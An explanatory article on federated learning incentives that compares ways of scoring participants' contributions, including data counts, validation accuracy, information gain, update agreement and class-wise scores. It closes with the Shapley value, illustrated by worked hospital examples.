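# Measuring and rewarding contributions to federated learning without paying participants

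## What federated learning is and why participants may hold back

Federated learning lets several organisations or devices train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. For example, a group of hospitals can train a model to read chest scans, with each hospital training on its own patients' scans and sharing only the resulting changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for mobile phones, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training but often too private or too bulky to collect in one place.

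The usual reward for taking part is the finished model. Everyone gets the same one, however much they contribute, so a participant whose data is costly to gather may do better by contributing little and collecting the model anyway. Some remedies pay participants for their contributions, while others instead give better models to those who contribute more.

### One round of training

A central computer, the server, coordinates the training but never sees the participants' raw data. It starts with a model whose parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) are random. The group then repeats the same round until the model stops improving or reaches a preset limit:

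1. The server sends the current model to the participants.
2. Each participant trains that model further on its own data.
3. Each participant sends back its update, meaning the change that its training made to the parameters.
4. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the model, which then opens the next round.

McMahan and colleagues gave this procedure the name federated averaging. The average gives more weight to participants with more data. If participant *k* holds *n_k* of the group's *n* training examples, and its local training turns the shared model into *w_k*, then the new shared model is

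*w_new* = Σ_k (*n_k* / *n*) · *w_k*

A hospital with 8,000 of the group's 10,000 scans therefore has four-fifths of the weight.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not always work. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged each pair. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone. The server therefore begins every round by sending out a common model. This need for a common starting point makes it difficult to give participants different models during training.

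Participants' data also tends to differ in amount, labels or other features. Papers call such data non-IID or heterogeneous. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) gives the examples of hospitals whose patients differ by region and population, and banks whose customers have different economic backgrounds and investment habits. These differences make training harder. They also make contributions harder to judge, because federated averaging weights each participant's update only by its number of examples. A small clinic that sees a rare disease may improve the model more than a large hospital whose scans resemble everyone else's.

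### Institutions and devices

Two different kinds of group use these same four steps. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "cross-silo" training, typically among 2 to 100 organisations, from "cross-device" training, which can involve as many as ten billion phones and other devices. Organisations are almost always available, the server can identify each one, and each can take part in every round. A phone will probably take part only once in a given training task, the server cannot contact it individually, and 5% or more of the phones in a round typically drop out before finishing.

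Most model-reward schemes suit institutions but not phones, because the server has to track who contributed what from one round to the next and send a particular model to a particular recipient. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) points out that a phone may disconnect after contributing and never receive an improved model. It also notes that proposed reputation schemes for devices are impossible to run when the server keeps no record of each device's past behaviour.

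Phone owners also make few decisions that a reward could influence. Huang and colleagues observe that Google's next-word prediction trains automatically inside an app. A bank or a hospital, by contrast, can weigh the costs, negotiate terms and sign a contract.

### What taking part costs

An organisation has usually spent money collecting, cleaning and often hand-labelling its data before training begins. Training then takes computing power and network capacity, although this seems to be a minor expense for institutions. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects and heard few worries about the scale of computing, since the models and datasets were generally small. Setting up the system was the heavier burden. Organisations can have different names for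 the same data field, such as "location" and "address", and every organisation's legal team has to give its approval.

Participants still face a privacy risk when they keep their raw data, because the updates they send contain information about it. For example, McMahan and colleagues note that if a model uses word counts, the non-zero entries of an update can show exactly which words a user typed. Larger models are harder to attack, but Huang and colleagues describe attacks that test whether a particular record was in the training data, and others that reconstruct data similar to the training data.

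A company may also hold back because its data makes its predictions better than its competitors', and a shared model would pass part of that advantage to them. The people whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed named intellectual property as a major concern. They also said that participants with the least data, or the worst, tend to gain the most from a shared model, because their standalone models (the ones they could train from their own data) are weak. Participants with plenty of good data, whom the group needs most, therefore have the least to gain.

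Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, call the result a participation dilemma. Each participant bears its own burdens immediately, while the benefits are uncertain, arrive later and go to everyone.

Equal rewards make this worse. *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards* (Wu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2024) treats the quality of the model a participant receives as a function of that participant's contribution and everyone else's combined contribution, with diminishing returns to both. The participant chooses how much to contribute by comparing the gain in quality with the cost. As an invented example, suppose that labelling another 1,000 scans would raise the accuracy of a hospital's standalone model from 80% to 85%, but would raise the accuracy of a model shared with nine similar hospitals only from 92% to 92.3%. The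 labelling costs the same in both cases, but the hospital gains far less accuracy from it in the group, and it benefits from the other nine hospitals' contributions even if it labels nothing. All ten hospitals therefore have good reason to stop labelling.

A free-rider is a participant that takes the shared model while contributing little or nothing. Wu and colleagues cite an extreme case from earlier theoretical work, in which only the participant with the lowest costs contributes anything.

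Real networks of institutions have so far used cruder methods. According to Kuo and colleagues, they ask members for roughly equal contributions, bind them with legal contracts and give everyone the same final model. The organisations that run these networks do not actively consider algorithms for scoring and rewarding contributions. The interviewees' projects included one real-world case of contribution scoring, which academic researchers carried out on a system separate from the network. Free-riding is probably a smaller problem in existing networks, where partners are under contract, than the theory suggests. But Kuo and colleagues also found that collaborations tend to form only between organisations of similar size, so the groups in which contributions would differ most, and for which a reward scheme would matter, may never get started.

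### The case for and against money

*Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons for not using money to compensate participants that give more than they get. First, participants such as hospitals mainly want better predictions. Second, there may be no money to pay them, since a shared diagnostic model may not earn anything and a government sponsor may not be free to pay firms out of taxes. Third, if the participants have to fund the payments, they will argue about the total, and some with valuable data will be unable to afford the fee.

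Another objection is timing. Wu and colleagues note that most schemes pay participants when training ends, but participants bear costs throughout and can leave partway through.

Agreeing on a price is also hard. There is no accepted rate for converting a contribution to a model into dollars, and a dataset's value depends on what the other participants already hold. *Fair Multi-party Machine Learning (2019)* mentions surveys reporting that people do not regard data and money as exchangeable.

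These arguments all assume that participants want the model, but many potential contributors do not. *Trade-off between Payoff and Model Rewards in Shapley-Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2022) gives the example of a company that trains a model on its users' data and pays them for it. The users have no product to put the model in, so a more accurate copy is worth nothing to them. Researchers still study paid schemes for this kind of market. *CARE* (Liu, Chan and colleagues, 2025), for instance, studies buyers with limited budgets who hire workers to train models. The workers have their own costs and will not do the job for free.

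Money also helps inside a group that does want the model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that rewarding participants only with models shuts out those that have poor data but would happily pay for a good model, while charging fees shuts out those that have excellent data but no budget. Under the mixed scheme they propose, participants that contribute less than the average pay into a pool, those that contribute more draw from it, and anyone who cannot afford the full payment accepts a weaker model. This requires a fixed exchange rate between model performance and money, which critics of payment say no one can settle. Payment is hard to improve on where there is an outside buyer or an accepted price. Model rewards make more sense when the contributors are also the users and there is little cash to share out.

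### A reward that costs almost nothing to copy

Money must be divided among participants, but the server can send the same trained model to five hospitals as easily as to one. Sim and colleagues call model rewards freely replicable, and recent work such as *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) makes the same assumption.

The best model that all *n* participants can train together has some value, *v(N)*. If the group sold that model and divided the proceeds, the payments would add up to *v(N)*, so a larger share for one participant would mean a smaller share for another. When the rewards are models instead, each participant can receive one worth up to *v(N)*, and the total can reach *n* times *v(N)* if everyone receives the best model.

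Giving one participant a weaker model therefore leaves nothing extra for the others. If the group has a model with 92% accuracy and a low contributor receives one with 85%, somebody has deliberately made that participant's model worse. In Sim and colleagues' scheme, a trusted central party does this by adding random noise to the pooled data before training that participant's model. Participants in this scheme hand over their data, so it is not strictly federated. The justification must be that the prospect of a worse model persuades participants to contribute, or that large contributors would find identical rewards unfair and stay away. Both reasons are open to objection when a small hospital's doctors, say, use the worse model.

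In theory, a coordinator does not always need to withhold the best model from some participants. *Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a coordinator who wants the most accurate shared model possible and sets a contract for each participant. If the coordinator can observe each participant's data costs, the best policy is to give everyone the best model and require as much data from each as it will supply without preferring to work alone. If costs are private, a participant with low costs can claim high ones to get easier terms. Attaching a weaker model to those terms makes the false claim less attractive.

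Federated learning adds a practical obstacle, since the server sends participants the current shared model at the start of every round. Sending out degraded copies at the end is too late. As Wu and colleagues note, the participants already have the good model from training.

### Three meanings of fairness

Unequal rewards are based on collaborative fairness, the principle that participants who contribute more should receive better models. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) state this principle for rewards of either money or models in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*. They add that a participant's reward should depend on what the others contribute, so data that duplicates other participants' data earns less than it would if nobody else had it.

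Much of the research on "fairness" in federated learning uses the word to mean something other than collaborative fairness. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) lists several current meanings, two of which are easy to confuse with collaborative fairness. One is equal accuracy across participants, so that the shared model works about as well on each participant's data. The other is fairness to demographic groups, which requires that the model perform no worse for people of a particular age, gender or race.

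The aims can conflict. For example, a rural hospital may have few scans, and the shared model may make many mistakes on them. A method for equal accuracy may give that hospital's errors extra weight in training. Németh and colleagues describe one that does this for any participant with a large error. A scheme for collaborative fairness may instead send the hospital a worse model because it contributed little. Neither approach addresses whether the model misses more tumours in women than in men, which could happen at every hospital in the group. Checking for that is difficult because the server would need sensitive details about patients that federated learning is meant to keep from it.

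### The order of design decisions

The designer of a model-reward scheme for collaborative fairness must first decide what counts as a contribution, such as the amount of data or its effect on the shared model's accuracy, and then choose a method for scoring each participant's contribution. The best-known method, the Shapley value, averages the improvement a participant brings over all the orders in which the group could have assembled, which takes a lot of computation. Privacy protections further complicate scoring because they can hide individual updates from the server.

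After scoring the contributions, the designer needs a rule that converts the scores into reward levels, meaning the quality of model that each participant should get. If the scheme also aims to draw out data that participants would otherwise withhold, the reward for an extra contribution has to outweigh the burden of making it. The server must then produce models of different quality without harming the training for everyone. Participants will have reasons to game any rule by copying data or faking updates, so the scheme needs defences before anyone relies on it. It then needs a test of whether rewards follow contributions and whether each participant ends up better off than working alone.

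## Deciding what counts as a contribution

Suppose two hospitals and a clinic train a shared model to read chest scans. A general hospital supplies 8,000 scans, a district hospital supplies 1,500 similar ones, and a small clinic supplies 500, including the group's only examples of a rare tumour. The clinic has contributed 5% of the scans but nearly all of the model's accuracy on that tumour. The three have to decide which of these matters to them before anyone can calculate a score.

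Deciding what counts as a contribution means choosing a value function, a rule *v(S)* that gives a number to what a coalition *S* (any subset of the participants) can achieve. If *v* is accuracy, and the two larger hospitals reach 88% together and 90% once the clinic joins, then the clinic's marginal contribution to that pair is two percentage points. A different value function would give a different figure for the same scans. The Shapley value takes *v* as given, so calculating it carefully cannot make up for a poor choice of *v*.

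### Counting data or computing

The simplest *v(S)* is the number of training examples that *S* holds. Federated averaging already uses these numbers as weights, and the server needs only a count from each participant. However, participants have a reason to exaggerate their counts once rewards depend on them. Duplicate and mislabelled scans also count as much as new, correctly labelled ones. In the example, the district hospital gets three times the clinic's credit for scans that may improve the model very little.

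A group could instead count work, such as hours of computing or passes through the data. In *A Survey for Federated Learning Evaluations*, Chai, Wang and colleagues (2023) note that participants with different processors can train at very different speeds. Counting hours therefore favours slow machines. Counting training steps avoids that problem, but more steps do not always improve the model. Chai and colleagues explain that when data is uneven across participants, extra local training between rounds of averaging pulls the shared model further from the best one.

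The server would also have to trust or verify logs from the participants' own machines. Rewarding effort makes some sense where computing is scarce and only a few participants have suitable hardware. For institutions, computing is usually a minor expense, so it is a weak basis for rewarding them.

### Accuracy on a shared validation set

Most schemes build a model from a coalition's data or updates, then test it on a shared validation set of labelled examples that no participant uses for training. The server can measure accuracy, which is the share of correct answers, or loss, an error measure that also depends on the model's confidence in each answer. Both are close to what participants joined to get, which is a model that predicts well.

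*Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) defines *v(S)* as the fall in validation loss when the server combines only the updates from *S*. If participant *i*'s update is similar to those already in *S*, adding it hardly changes the loss, so *i*'s marginal contribution, *v(S ∪ {i})* − *v(S)*, is close to zero. The district hospital would earn little for joining after the general hospital. Estimating each update's effect from the slope of the loss at the current model takes less computation, but a redundant update can then get as much credit as if nobody else had sent a similar one.

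Testing so many combinations takes time. In *Lightweight and Robust Federated Data Valuation*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replace the repeated tests with gradient calculations that estimate each participant's influence with little computation. Their method still needs a public validation set, and somebody has to decide what goes into it.

Sim and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two private hospitals that pool their data to predict diabetes. One mainly wants accurate predictions for women, and the other for young patients. A validation set of mostly women would favour data that improves predictions for them, so the second hospital could fairly object. Even if each hospital donated some records, the two would still have to agree on the proportions. Their patients may also change after the model goes into use.

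The choice of validation set can greatly alter scores. Sim and colleagues divided 800 training examples among participants in five different ways, then scored each division with ten validation sets of 200 examples each. The participants' relative scores varied widely from one validation set to another, and participants scored much lower when their data differed from the validation examples. Sim and colleagues still say that validation accuracy would be the better measure if everyone could agree on a validation set, but they think such agreement is unlikely.

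### Information gain

Their alternative measures how much a coalition's data reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters. It requires a Bayesian model, which assigns probabilities to many possible parameter values where an ordinary model settles on one set. For a coalition *C* with combined data *D_C*, the value is

*v(C)* = *H(θ)* − *H(θ | D_C)*

Here *θ* stands for the parameters and *H* for entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread over the parameters' possible values. *H(θ)* is the uncertainty before training, and *H(θ | D_C)* is the uncertainty that remains after training on the coalition's data. The difference is the information gain, which can be calculated without choosing any test patients.

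An empty coalition has a value of zero, and adding a participant never lowers the value. The same data adds at most as much value to a coalition that already has more data as to one that has less. This last property depends on the assumption that the participants' datasets are independent of one another once the parameters are known.

A model with one unknown quantity shows the diminishing returns. If the initial belief about that quantity has a variance of 1, and each measurement has random error with a variance of 1, the information gain from *n* measurements is ½ ln(1 + *n*). A first participant with ten measurements brings a gain of 1.20. A second participant with ten more raises the total to 1.52, so its marginal contribution is only 0.32.

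The formula for a linear model exposes a weakness. Sim and colleagues give it as

*v* = ½ log |*I* + *Σ₀XᵀX* / *σ²*|

where *X* holds the inputs, *Σ₀* describes the initial uncertainty, *σ²* is the variance of the random error, *I* is the identity matrix and the bars denote a determinant. The outcomes that the model is learning to predict appear nowhere in it. If the group fixes *σ²* in advance, a hospital that recorded its patients' outcomes wrongly gets the same score as one that recorded them correctly.

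More information gain did not always bring better predictions either. Sim and colleagues tested their scheme on the progression of diabetes in 442 patients and on California house prices. In each test, three participants received reward models with at least as much information gain as their standalone models. About 15% of the time, the reward model predicted worse than the standalone model, measured by the probability assigned to the correct answers. Sim and colleagues say some of these cases may be due to chance.

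They also identified conditions that make such failures more common. Predictions on the diabetes data improved in 631 of 750 cases with a suitable model, but in only 388 with an unsuitable one. A model can also become more confident as it gains data, and the measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. This matters most when participants already have enough data, or good enough prior knowledge, to predict well alone, so information gain works best for groups whose members all have weak standalone models.

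Information gain is also hard to use in federated learning, because Sim and colleagues calculate it from pooled data and tested it only on small models. For the house prices, they treated 60% of the dataset as public, trained most of a neural network on that portion, and calculated information gain only for the final layer.

### Agreement with the group's update

A server can score participants without a validation set or a Bayesian model by comparing the updates it already receives. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, CGSV, which gives a higher score to a participant whose update points in nearly the same direction as the group's average. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two in opposite directions.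 The server must see each participant's update to calculate this.

Agreement with other participants is a reasonable sign of quality when everyone has similar data, since a careless or broken participant will tend to stand out, but it is a poor sign when participants have good reasons to differ. Some methods for choosing which participants train in each round instead favour updates that diverge from the rest. *MUC-FL* (2026) warns that this confuses "different" with "valuable". For example, an update of random numbers would be very different from everyone else's but worth nothing.

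### Why rare data scores badly

The clinic with the rare tumour scores poorly on both agreement and average accuracy. Suppose 1% of the validation scans show the tumour. If the clinic's data raises accuracy on those scans from zero to 80%, overall accuracy rises by only 0.8 percentage points. Another participant that raises accuracy on all the other scans by two points raises overall accuracy by almost two points, and so earns more than twice the credit.

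Suppose agreement is measured on a model with two parameters, the second of which controls how readily it reports the tumour. Nine hospitals have never seen the tumour, so their training lowers that parameter slightly, and each sends the update (1, −0.1). The clinic, which has seen it, sends (0.3, 1). The average is (0.93, 0.01), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with each hospital's update and only 0.30 with the clinic's. The clinic gets the lowest score because it is the only participant with something new to teach the model.

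*Is Shapley Value fair?* (2021) conjectures that the Shapley value cannot fairly assess Mavericks, its name for participants that alone, or almost alone, hold one or more classes (the categories that a model learns to tell apart). Yang, Jarin and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this in *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning*. They tested five participants on a set of handwritten digits, with one participant holding every example of one digit. Including that participant improved the shared model, yet its average Shapley score was considerably lower than the others'.

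The dataset contained about equal numbers of each digit, so scarcity in the validation set cannot fully explain this result. Averaging the updates probably also diluted what the model learned from the Maverick's data. Whatever the cause, a group can still use the Shapley value with a different value function.

### Scoring each class separately

Yang, Buyukates and Markopoulou (2025), in *Rewarding the Rare*, do this by giving more weight to the classes on which the model performs worst. The 2024 version of the work sets out the calculation. The server first finds the accuracy *v^c* on the validation examples of each class *c*, and calculates a separate Shapley value *φ_i^c* for each participant and class. It then gives the class a weight

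*β^c* = exp((1 − *v^c*) / *T*) / Σ_k exp((1 − *v^k*) / *T*)

where the sum runs over all classes and the setting *T* controls how strongly the weights favour difficult ones. The participant's score for the round is Σ_c *β^c* · *φ_i^c*. With two classes and *T* = 0.5, for example, a class with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 0.20 and a class with 20% accuracy gets 0.80. As the model improves on the difficult class, the weight on that class falls.

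The 2024 experiments used 50 participants, with a tenth of them training in each round. Two participants each held a class that nobody else had. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 82.9%, compared with 73.8% for ordinary federated averaging. A model that cannot recognise two of the ten digits can reach only about 80%, so the ordinary method had probably learned little about the two digits held by single participants. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figures were 64.8% and 60.9%.

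These gains do not prove that the scores were fair, because the server also used the scores to choose who trained and then combined only the updates from the best-performing subset. The 2024 work did not test attackers that pretend to be Mavericks. *Rewarding the Rare* adds tests with adversaries and free-riders, and reports better models and better recognition of valuable participants in those conditions too. The server still needs labelled validation examples of every rare class, which it may not be able to get.

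Ukaye and colleagues do without validation data. Their method, CELM, examines each participant's model for signs that it has learned a class:

1. The server starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the model's raw output for one class. A model that has trained on many examples of the class should reach a high output.
2. The server subtracts a baseline from that output, which it obtains by doing the same with the previous shared model and averaging over all classes. It replaces any negative result with zero.
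3. For each class, the server divides the participant's result by the total for all participants.
4. The participant's score is the average of these shares over all classes.

The shared model soon learns every class and passes that knowledge to all participants, which would make it harder to tell what each one contributed. The server therefore scores participants only in the first 5% of rounds, while they keep their own final layers, and then holds the scores fixed. It uses these scores as weights when it averages the participants' models.

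Ukaye and colleagues compared CELM with other scoring methods in groups of five that included participants with rare classes. They used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

| Scoring method | Rare-class accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | Rare-class accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal weights | 81.76% | 39.95% |
| Validation set (CFFL) | 82.99% | 44.69% |
| Agreement (CGSV) | 0.00% | 0.00% |
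| Class-wise evidence (CELM) | 90.77% | 61.21% |

The zeros exaggerate the effect of rare classes on agreement scores. Something else was probably wrong too, because CGSV reached only 46% to 63% overall accuracy on five other divisions of the clothing images, where equal weighting reached 81% to 85%.

Ukaye and colleagues tested the scores more directly by putting a Maverick and a free-rider in the same group. They measured how reliably a low score identified the free-rider, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. CELM reached 1.00 on both datasets. CGSV reached 0.79 on the clothing images but 0.08 on CIFAR-10, where it usually scored the free-rider higher than the genuine participants.

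CELM also beat the other scoring methods on medical images that were already divided among six participants. Its accuracy, averaged equally over the classes, was 70.2%, compared with 62.6% for the next-best method.

The method needs extra computation for each participant and class, and Ukaye and colleagues tested it only on small groups. A model with badly calibrated confidence can distort the scores, and the method assumes that nobody is trying to corrupt the training. The method also weights all classes equally, which is a decision about value. In a ten-class task, the only participant with evidence for a class gets a tenth of all the credit for that class alone, whether or not anyone else needs to recognise it.

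### Different patients with the same diagnoses

Class-wise scores miss some important differences between participants. Two hospitals may have the same proportion of cancer cases but see patients who differ in age, medical history and test results. Researchers call this covariate shift, or imbalanced covariate shift when participants also hold different amounts of data.

*Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses 259,480 US patient records to predict pancreatic cancer, treating each state as a participant. It compares three contribution scores, one based on agreement between updates and two on validation performance, with the accuracy of each state's standalone model. Each state's share of the data tracked that accuracy more closely than any of the three scores did.

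This is a reason not to assume that an elaborate score is better than a count. But standalone accuracy is a doubtful standard for contribution, because a participant with a weak standalone model may hold data that the others lack, as the clinic does, and a state with an excellent model may add nothing new.

Yu and colleagues responded by dropping explicit scores. In their method, FedAKD, each participant keeps a local model alongside its copy of the shared one. The participant first trains the local model on its own data and on the shared model's predictions, then updates the shared copy using only the examples that the local model classifies correctly. The server averages the copies, weighting them by amount of data as usual. Participants that classify more examples correctly therefore have more influence.

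On the patient records, FedAKD scored 78.4 for fairness, compared with 70.5 for the best competing method and −12.6 for federated averaging. This score is 100 times the correlation between participants' standalone accuracy and their accuracy after working together. If every state had simply kept its standalone model, the score would have been a perfect 100. Average accuracy rose only from 70.4% for standalone models to 71.2%. FedAKD may be a good way to train on such data, but the experiment does not show that it rewards contributions to other participants.

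### Reliability, resilience and demographic fairness

All the value functions so far concern how much the model learns or how well it predicts. A hospital group might also care whether the model copes with blurred scans, or whether it treats men and women alike. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, scored participants on accuracy and on three further properties of the shared model *M*:

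- Reliability is the share of predictions that stay the same after the tester adds random noise to the input: 1 − Pr[*M(x)* ≠ *M(x + noise)*].
- Resilience is the share of correct predictions that survive a deliberate attack, in which the tester makes small changes to the input to cause a mistake.
- Demographic fairness is 1 minus the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in how often the model gives a particular prediction.

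The server needs test data for all three, and demographic fairness also requires group labels. Pejo used census-style records, CIFAR-10 photographs and film reviews, with 4 and 20 participants and even and uneven data splits. The records included each person's sex, but the photographs had no natural groups, so Pejo turned 5% of each class grey and treated those images as a group. The reviews had no fairness score.

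No participant led on every measure, and some that raised accuracy did nothing for the other properties or made them worse. With 20 participants, rankings by accuracy had almost no relation to the other rankings, with all 16 correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the groups of four, 11 of 16 correlations fell outside that range. The strongest was −0.39, for resilience on unevenly divided photographs, where the participants that helped accuracy most tended to help resilience least. But rankings of only four participants are unstable, and most of the scores varied a lot between repeated runs.

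Reliability and resilience were more strongly correlated, consistently above 0.5 in the groups of four with uneven data. A group that scores both may be crediting much the same thing twice.

None of the three measures is safe to use alone, because participants could earn high scores by making the model useless. A model that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly reliable, has no gap between groups, and gives an attacker no way to change its correct answers. A group that cares about these properties has to either combine them with accuracy and agree on the weights, or set a minimum for each and score only accuracy once the model meets those minimums. Pejo leaves the method of combining them to future work.

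### Choosing a value function

For groups with a trusted validation set that covers every participant's patients, accuracy or loss is the natural starting point, with a separate score for each class if some participants hold rare classes. The other measures mostly replace accuracy or loss when a group cannot assemble such a set, or supplement them when it wants to measure more than accuracy.

| Value function | What it measures | What the server needs | When it misleads | Where it fits best |
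|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Number of training examples | Honest counts | Data is duplicated, mislabelled or rare | Similar data of known quality |
| Effort or computing | Work supplied | Logs that it can verify | Hardware differs, or extra local training harms the shared model | Computing is the scarce resource |
| Validation accuracy or loss | Predictions on chosen examples | A trusted, representative validation set | Participants care about different cases, or some classes are rare | Everyone accepts the same test |
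| Class-wise validation accuracy | Predictions on each class, with more weight on difficult ones | Labelled validation examples of every class | Differences lie within classes, or a class has too few test examples | Some participants hold rare classes |
| Class-wise evidence from models | Signs that a participant's model has learned each class | Individual updates and extra computing | Models are badly calibrated, or some classes matter much more than others | Small groups with rare classes and no validation set |
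| Information gain | Reduction in uncertainty about the parameters | A suitable Bayesian model and, in Sim and colleagues' scheme, the pooled data | The model is unsuitable, outcomes are wrong, or standalone models are already good | Small models and no agreed test |
| Agreement with the combined update | Similarity to the rest of the group | Individual updates | A participant's data is unusual but useful | Participants have similar data |
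| Reliability, resilience or demographic fairness | Stability under noise or attack, or equal treatment of groups | Suitable test data, with group labels for fairness | The group uses it without also scoring accuracy | The group has agreed on goals beyond accuracy |

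## Calculating contribution scores with the Shapley value

A value function alone does not determine how to divide credit among participants, because each one's marginal contribution depends on who has already joined. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, accounts for this by averaging each participant's marginal contribution over every order in which the participants could have joined.

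### A worked example

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, measure value as the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over an untrained model. These invented figures give the gain for every coalition:

| Coalition | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gain | 24 | 18 | 6 | 27 | 30 | 24 | 33 |

A and B have overlapping data. Their separate gains add up to 42 points, but their combined gain is only 27, so 15 points overlap. C's data comes from different patients and adds 6 points to any coalition.

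The hospitals can join in six orders. The next table shows how much accuracy rises when each one arrives.

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, B, C | 24 | 3 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 24 | 3 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 9 | 18 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 18 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 24 | 3 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 18 | 6 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **16.5** | **10.5** | **6** |

An equivalent formula works from coalitions, so nobody has to list the orders:

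*φ_i* = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v(S ∪ {i})* − *v(S)* ]

The sum runs over every coalition *S* that leaves out participant *i*. *N* is the full group of *n* participants, and |*S*| is the size of *S*. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. For hospital A, this share is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for B alone, 1/6 for C alone and 1/3 for B and C together. A's score is therefore 24/3 + 9/6 + 24/6 + 9/3 = 16.5, as before.

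### Why leave-one-out gives a different ranking

The leave-one-out score takes much less computation. It is the fall in value when one participant leaves the full group, so A scores 33 − 24 = 9, B scores 33 − 30 = 3 and C scores 33 − 27 = 6.

| Score | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shapley value | 16.5 | 10.5 | 6 | 33 |
| Leave-one-out | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

B ranks above C on the Shapley value and below C on leave-one-out. Removing B reduces the group's performance only slightly, because A still supplies most of the same information. But B joins before A in half of the possible orders, and then it gets the credit for the 15 overlapping points. The Shapley value therefore splits those points equally between A and B, 7.5 each, while leave-one-out credits them to neither.

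Leave-one-out correctly measures what the group would lose if one hospital left and the others stayed, but it is a poor guide to what several hospitals are worth together. Hospitals A and B score 9 and 3, yet the group would lose 27 points if both left. Two hospitals with identical data would each score zero, even if the model depended heavily on that data.

### What the four axioms mean for a group of hospitals

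The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only scoring rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, for every possible value function:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to *v(N)*, the value of the full group. The three hospitals' scores add up to 33, so no part of the gain goes uncredited.
- **Symmetry:** two hospitals that would add the same amount to every coalition get the same score, whatever their size or reputation.
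- **Null player:** a hospital that adds nothing to any coalition scores zero.
- **Additivity:** if the value is the sum of two measures, each hospital's score is the sum of its scores on the two. A group can therefore score correct diagnoses of pneumonia and of tumours separately and add the results.

Efficiency matters more when the reward is money than when it is a model, because the server can copy a model for everyone. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022) leave efficiency out of their definition of fairness in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* because they think it does not suit machine learning. Symmetry and the null-player axiom are more useful here, since they are close to what participants would call equal treatment. However, all four axioms hold only relative to the chosen value function, and scores that only approximate the Shapley value are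 not guaranteed to satisfy them.

### The cost of exact scores

A group of *n* participants has 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty one. Three hospitals have eight coalitions, ten have 1,024, and twenty have 1,048,576. Calculating the Shapley value exactly may require training a separate model for each coalition, and every training run uses the participants' own computers.

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) gives a much higher figure of 10!, or 3,628,800, retrainings for ten participants. This is the number of orders in which the participants can join. Many orders produce the same coalitions, so a server that stores its results needs to train only 1,023 models.

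Calculating exact scores still takes a lot of training. Wei, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning*, did it for a small neural network on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from thousands of writers. It took 14 minutes with three participants and nearly 27 hours with ten. A model made of decision trees, which trains much faster, took 38 minutes with ten participants on census records. A group of this size with a fast-training model can do the full calculation and avoid the approximation errors described below.

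### Sampling joining orders and stopping early

Larger groups can average over a random sample of joining orders:

1. The server puts the participants in a random order.
2. It adds them to an empty coalition one at a time and records the rise in value at each step.
3. It repeats this with new random orders and averages each participant's results.

The estimates are correct on average, and sampling four times as many orders halves the typical error. In the example, B adds either 3 or 18 points depending on whether it comes before A. After 100 random orders, its estimated score would typically be off by about 0.75 points.

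A firm guarantee is more expensive. Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, give a sufficient number of orders as

(2*r*² / *ε*²) · log(2*m* / *δ*)

where *m* is the number of participants, *r* is the most that one participant could change the value, *ε* is the largest acceptable error, and *δ* is the acceptable chance that anyone's error exceeds it. With ten participants, suppose one of them could in principle change accuracy by 100 points, and the group wants errors of at most 10 points with 95% certainty. The formula then requires about 1,200 orders, or 12,000 tests, when testing all 1,024 coalitions would give exact scores. For small groups, guarantees like this are useful only when no participant can change the value by much.

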